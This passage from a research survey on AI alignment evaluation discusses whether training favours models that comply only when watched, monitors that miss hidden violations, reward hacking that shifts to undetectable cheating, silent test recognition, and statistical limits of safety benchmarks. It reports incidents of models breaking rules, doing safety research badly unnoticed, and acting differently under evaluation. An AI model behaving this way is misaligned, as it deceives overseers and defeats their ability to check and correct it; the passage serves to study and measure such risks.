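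Training also penalises violations only when it detects them. One agent might always keep the message confidential, while another does so only where a disclosure would be caught. Both earn the same reward where training detects disclosures, and unscored episodes provide no reward signal about either. But if a grader misses a disclosure that was the only way to close the deal, the second agent earns more. The stronger the reward for finishing tasks, the more training favours that agent. Baum and colleagues don't assume that the model has secret goals. In the three-policy example, the small lead in reward would come from missed violations.

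This argument is clearly right that training data with no examples of unnoticed conduct can't reveal how a model behaves when unnoticed, which is a case of underspecification. But that gap doesn't itself favour models that comply only when watched. When two ways of behaving earn equal rewards, prior training and inductive bias determine which one the model learns, and the documents used by Tice, Li and their colleagues changed those influences. Baum and colleagues accept that inductive biases may tilt the outcome, but object that nobody could check the result where it matters. Their objection is a reason to distrust a model, but it gives no reason to think that the model complies only when watched. They also concede that their point about prices doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations or explanations of the rules, though they say those data don't cover unnoticed conduct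 either.

The claim about selection depends on how often a missed violation is the only way to succeed. Such selection can happen. When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating their monitor could detect, their model switched to cheating the monitor couldn't detect. Biased reasoning could have a similar advantage, because it can hide a violation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. However, Anthropic also searched the model's reinforcement learning for milder biased reasoning, and found it in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The decline counts against strong selection in this case, although the search could only count what its classifier recognised.

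Some of the incidents fit the argument better than others. In the cases that Anthropic examined in September, the models never tried to conceal what they had done, and Mythos 5 rarely suspected an alignment test when AISI tested it later. Mythos 5 doesn't look like an agent that had calculated it wouldn't be caught. The newer Claude models fit better, since they behaved well and often suspected a test, but better training would also produce good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research is perhaps the closest match, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

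It is harder still to tell whether a model treats a rule as an absolute limit or as a consideration to weigh against others. Opus 4.7 stopped completely once the operator prohibited access, but it would have done so in either case if it gave the prohibition enough weight. Observed behaviour can show that a model gives a rule too little weight, but it can't show that nothing would outweigh the rule.

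Baum and colleagues recommend two remedies, and both make sense even if training doesn't select for conditional compliance. The first is to reward finished tasks less relative to honest failure. Results from the research model that gave up when allowed to, and from the Mythos 5 copy that practised on impossible tasks, suggest that this helps. The second is to remove the forbidden option altogether. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But access controls work only for violations that a developer can specify and block in advance, so they can't stop a model from quietly doing its research badly.

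## How to measure whether good behaviour has generalised

Access controls can't prevent every kind of misconduct, so developers also need to find out whether a model's good behaviour extends beyond its training. They usually test it on situations that weren't in the training data. But these "out-of-distribution" situations range from a slightly unusual question to a job nobody has ever given an AI, and good behaviour on the question is little evidence that the model would behave well in the job.

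### Near the training data and far from it

*Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd, 2026) compares the training data to an island. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks.

| Position | Forks in training | Fork in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the island | Various forks from various angles | A new fork of similar design, from familiar angles |
| Lake | Three or five tines | Four tines |
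| Bay | Three to five tines | Two or six tines |
| Open sea | Ordinary forks | Wooden, two tines, seen from below through a transparent table |

The four-tined fork lies between training examples, so a network that has learned that forks have a handle and tines should recognise it. The six-tined fork goes beyond the training data only in its number of tines, and Herd expects networks to get such cases wrong quite often.

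He thinks most evaluations of language models test situations only slightly outside the training data, whereas running the world would be far outside what a chatbot was trained on. He recommends training on more kinds of decision, such as whether to escape a developer's control when a user argues that this would prevent a disaster. Developers should also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision.

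How a test differs from training can matter more than how much it differs. For example, training on Anthropic's advice conversations improved behaviour on the blackmail test, even though the conversations had the same subject as the test but a different form.

A reader of Herd's post objects that nobody knows how to measure these distances for a language model. The reader argues that token sequences have no natural order, and that measuring distance by the model's surprise at a text is circular, because "out of distribution" already means unfamiliar text. Herd agrees that nobody has a good answer. He thinks the relevant dimensions depend on training and include abstract ones such as honesty. A model may represent being honest when someone can check and being honest in general as separate things, and training could reinforce the wrong one.

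Rough measurements are still possible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, using a model that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.19 between prompts within a benchmark but only 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of prompts, though requests from real attackers might be more similar to them.

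### Testing on unseen requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats generalisation as a question of sampling rather than distance. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples from the same source. Aligned-PAC applies the same question to requirements, namely how many a learner needs to do well on new requirements from the same source.

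A requirement has three parts: a loss that measures how badly the model behaves, a distribution of situations, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far its driving departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit how often it crashes in dangerous situations. Separate thresholds prevent slightly smoother ordinary driving from making up for more crashes in rare emergencies, which could happen with a single average.

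Let rₜ(h) be model h's average loss on requirement t, and τₜ the threshold, both between 0 and 1. The model's score over a collection Q of requirements is

R(h; Q) = average over t in Q of max(rₜ(h) − τₜ, 0)²

The score is zero if the model meets every requirement, and doing better than a threshold earns nothing extra. Developers train the model on some requirements and judge it on others from the same population. The misalignment gap is

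G(h) = R(h; whole population) − R(h; training requirements)

Suppose a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.4 on half of the population. Its gap is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also small, because a model that breaks every requirement equally badly has no gap.

OpenAI's experiment with health conversations had roughly this form, since the researchers rewarded behaviour in one domain and tested it in others. But they chose the evaluations instead of drawing them at random, so there is no statistical guarantee that the result holds for a wider population.

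### What a reliable estimate costs

The simple method tests the model on k examples from each of N fresh requirements, does the same for N random draws from the training requirements, and subtracts one score from the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the answer is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. The fresh requirements take 35,060 examples and the training requirements take the same number, for a total of 70,120.

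Each requirement needs several examples because noise makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose a requirement allows a model to fail up to half the time, and the model fails half the time. It meets the requirement, but on ten examples it will often fail six times or more. The score penalises those extra failures but gives no credit when the model fails fewer than five times, so it averages 0.0125 instead of zero. Using more examples of each requirement reduces this bias, but testing more requirements doesn't remove it.

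Even 70,120 examples give only a rough estimate, because the score squares each violation. If a model caused harm 31% of the time on every new requirement when the limit was 1%, its gap would be 0.09, so an estimate accurate to within 0.1 could still be zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient estimator. It checks many requirements with very few examples each, then corrects the resulting bias by checking fewer requirements with more examples each. The total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. The number of fresh requirements still grows with 1/ε², and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The saving is mostly theoretical. With the sample sizes in their proof, the new method would need about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1. It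 needs fewer examples than the simple method only when the error is below about 0.0015, and at that point both need around 20 billion.

A developer who only wants to reject bad models can use far fewer examples by accepting a model only if it passes every sampled requirement. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a model that only just meets its thresholds will probably also fail, by chance.

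### Training to meet every requirement

The paper's theorem about training covers only the requirements used in training. The method repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mix of requirements, tests it on fresh examples, and increases the weight of the requirements the model did badly on. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. With high probability, its average loss is below every training threshold if two conditions hold: some single model could meet all the requirements with room to spare, and the training procedure comes close to the best model for any weighting.

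That second assumption is strong. With 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires about 24,000 rounds, each of which involves training a model. The guarantee applies only to the average over those models, so some of them could be bad.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a model must meet before it will also meet unseen ones. The answer depends on the model's inductive bias, so Aligned-PAC provides a way to measure the outcome but doesn't predict it.

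### What the guarantee assumes

Every guarantee applies only to the population of requirements from which the tests are drawn, and someone has to build that population. A thousand requirements that are nearly identical can still leave out something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. The tests also have to be drawn independently, and the developer has to finalise the model before testing it. If the developer uses the results to choose or retrain a model, a guarantee for that model needs fresh tests.

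The method also works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use. Herd's readers point out that testing far from the training data makes this less likely, because very unusual situations look fake. One says that Anthropic had already tried Herd's proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it made the model better at recognising tests. Herd accepted this and called it bad news for alignment, though he thought more varied contexts might help.

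### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

An average can hide a severe failure. If a model fails completely on one requirement in 1,000, that failure adds at most 0.001 to its score, far less than the error in the example above. But someone who wants to cause harm won't choose situations at random, and once they find one where the model fails, they can keep using it.

Rare failures within a single requirement are just as easy to miss. Kaur calculates how often a model that sometimes causes harm would pass a test with no failures. The 520-prompt test in the table is the same size as AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

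| True rate of harm | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The figures treat prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain many versions of one template. If each template has 25 versions and their results have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, so Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are useless. But it places no limit on the harm rate in situations that the benchmark rarely or never samples, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

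Asking a question once can also miss harmful answers that the model gives only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, taking the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

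Angell and colleagues avoid so much sampling by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers common. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. This can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But they found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

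Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to estimate the risk over a much larger number of uses. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use and that attackers don't adapt, so it helps predict risk when a model is used more, but not when the situation changes.

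### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because it so often said it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from AISI on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

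To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, and to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. Three kinds of interpretability tool failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's activations, though this should have been an easy case because the model mostly relied on obvious cues. When its prompt identified it as a model that uses the symbol, it marked 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 0.2% in the agentic misalignment scenarios.

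Models that recognise they are being tested don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But suppressing Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested increased its misbehaviour. Developers would have to check whether recognising a test changes each model's behaviour.

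Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish two models that act alike in the tests and differently elsewhere. This follows almost directly from its assumptions and is a formal version of underspecification. A second result is more useful:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference in any behaviour's probability between tests and real use, which are assumed to be equally common. I is how much information the model's input carries about whether it is being tested. If the only clue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. Realistic tests therefore limit how differently a model can behave in real use. But a difference of up to ten percentage points is far too large for a harm whose probability must stay below one in 1,000.

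### Identical behaviour, different structure

Testing a model on every possible input would still not show how it produces its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with tiny networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything a network does. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which people chose images to breed from. The researchers then trained another network by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull.

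The Picbreeder network represented the skull's symmetry early and used it for both sides. The trained network built the two sides from disorganised pieces, and the symmetry appeared only in its final layer. When the researchers changed individual weights in the Picbreeder network, some changes altered the size of the mouth or made the skull wink. Changing individual weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be disorganised internally in the same way, but this is a hypothesis based on toy networks.

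Fine-tuning also changes weights, so two models that behave identically now could respond very differently to further training. Researchers can test this by training aligned models further on harmless data, as De la Fuente and Conmy did. But behaviour that survives doesn't necessarily come from a general value, as Khursheed and colleagues showed in experiments where a preference for cheese lasted.
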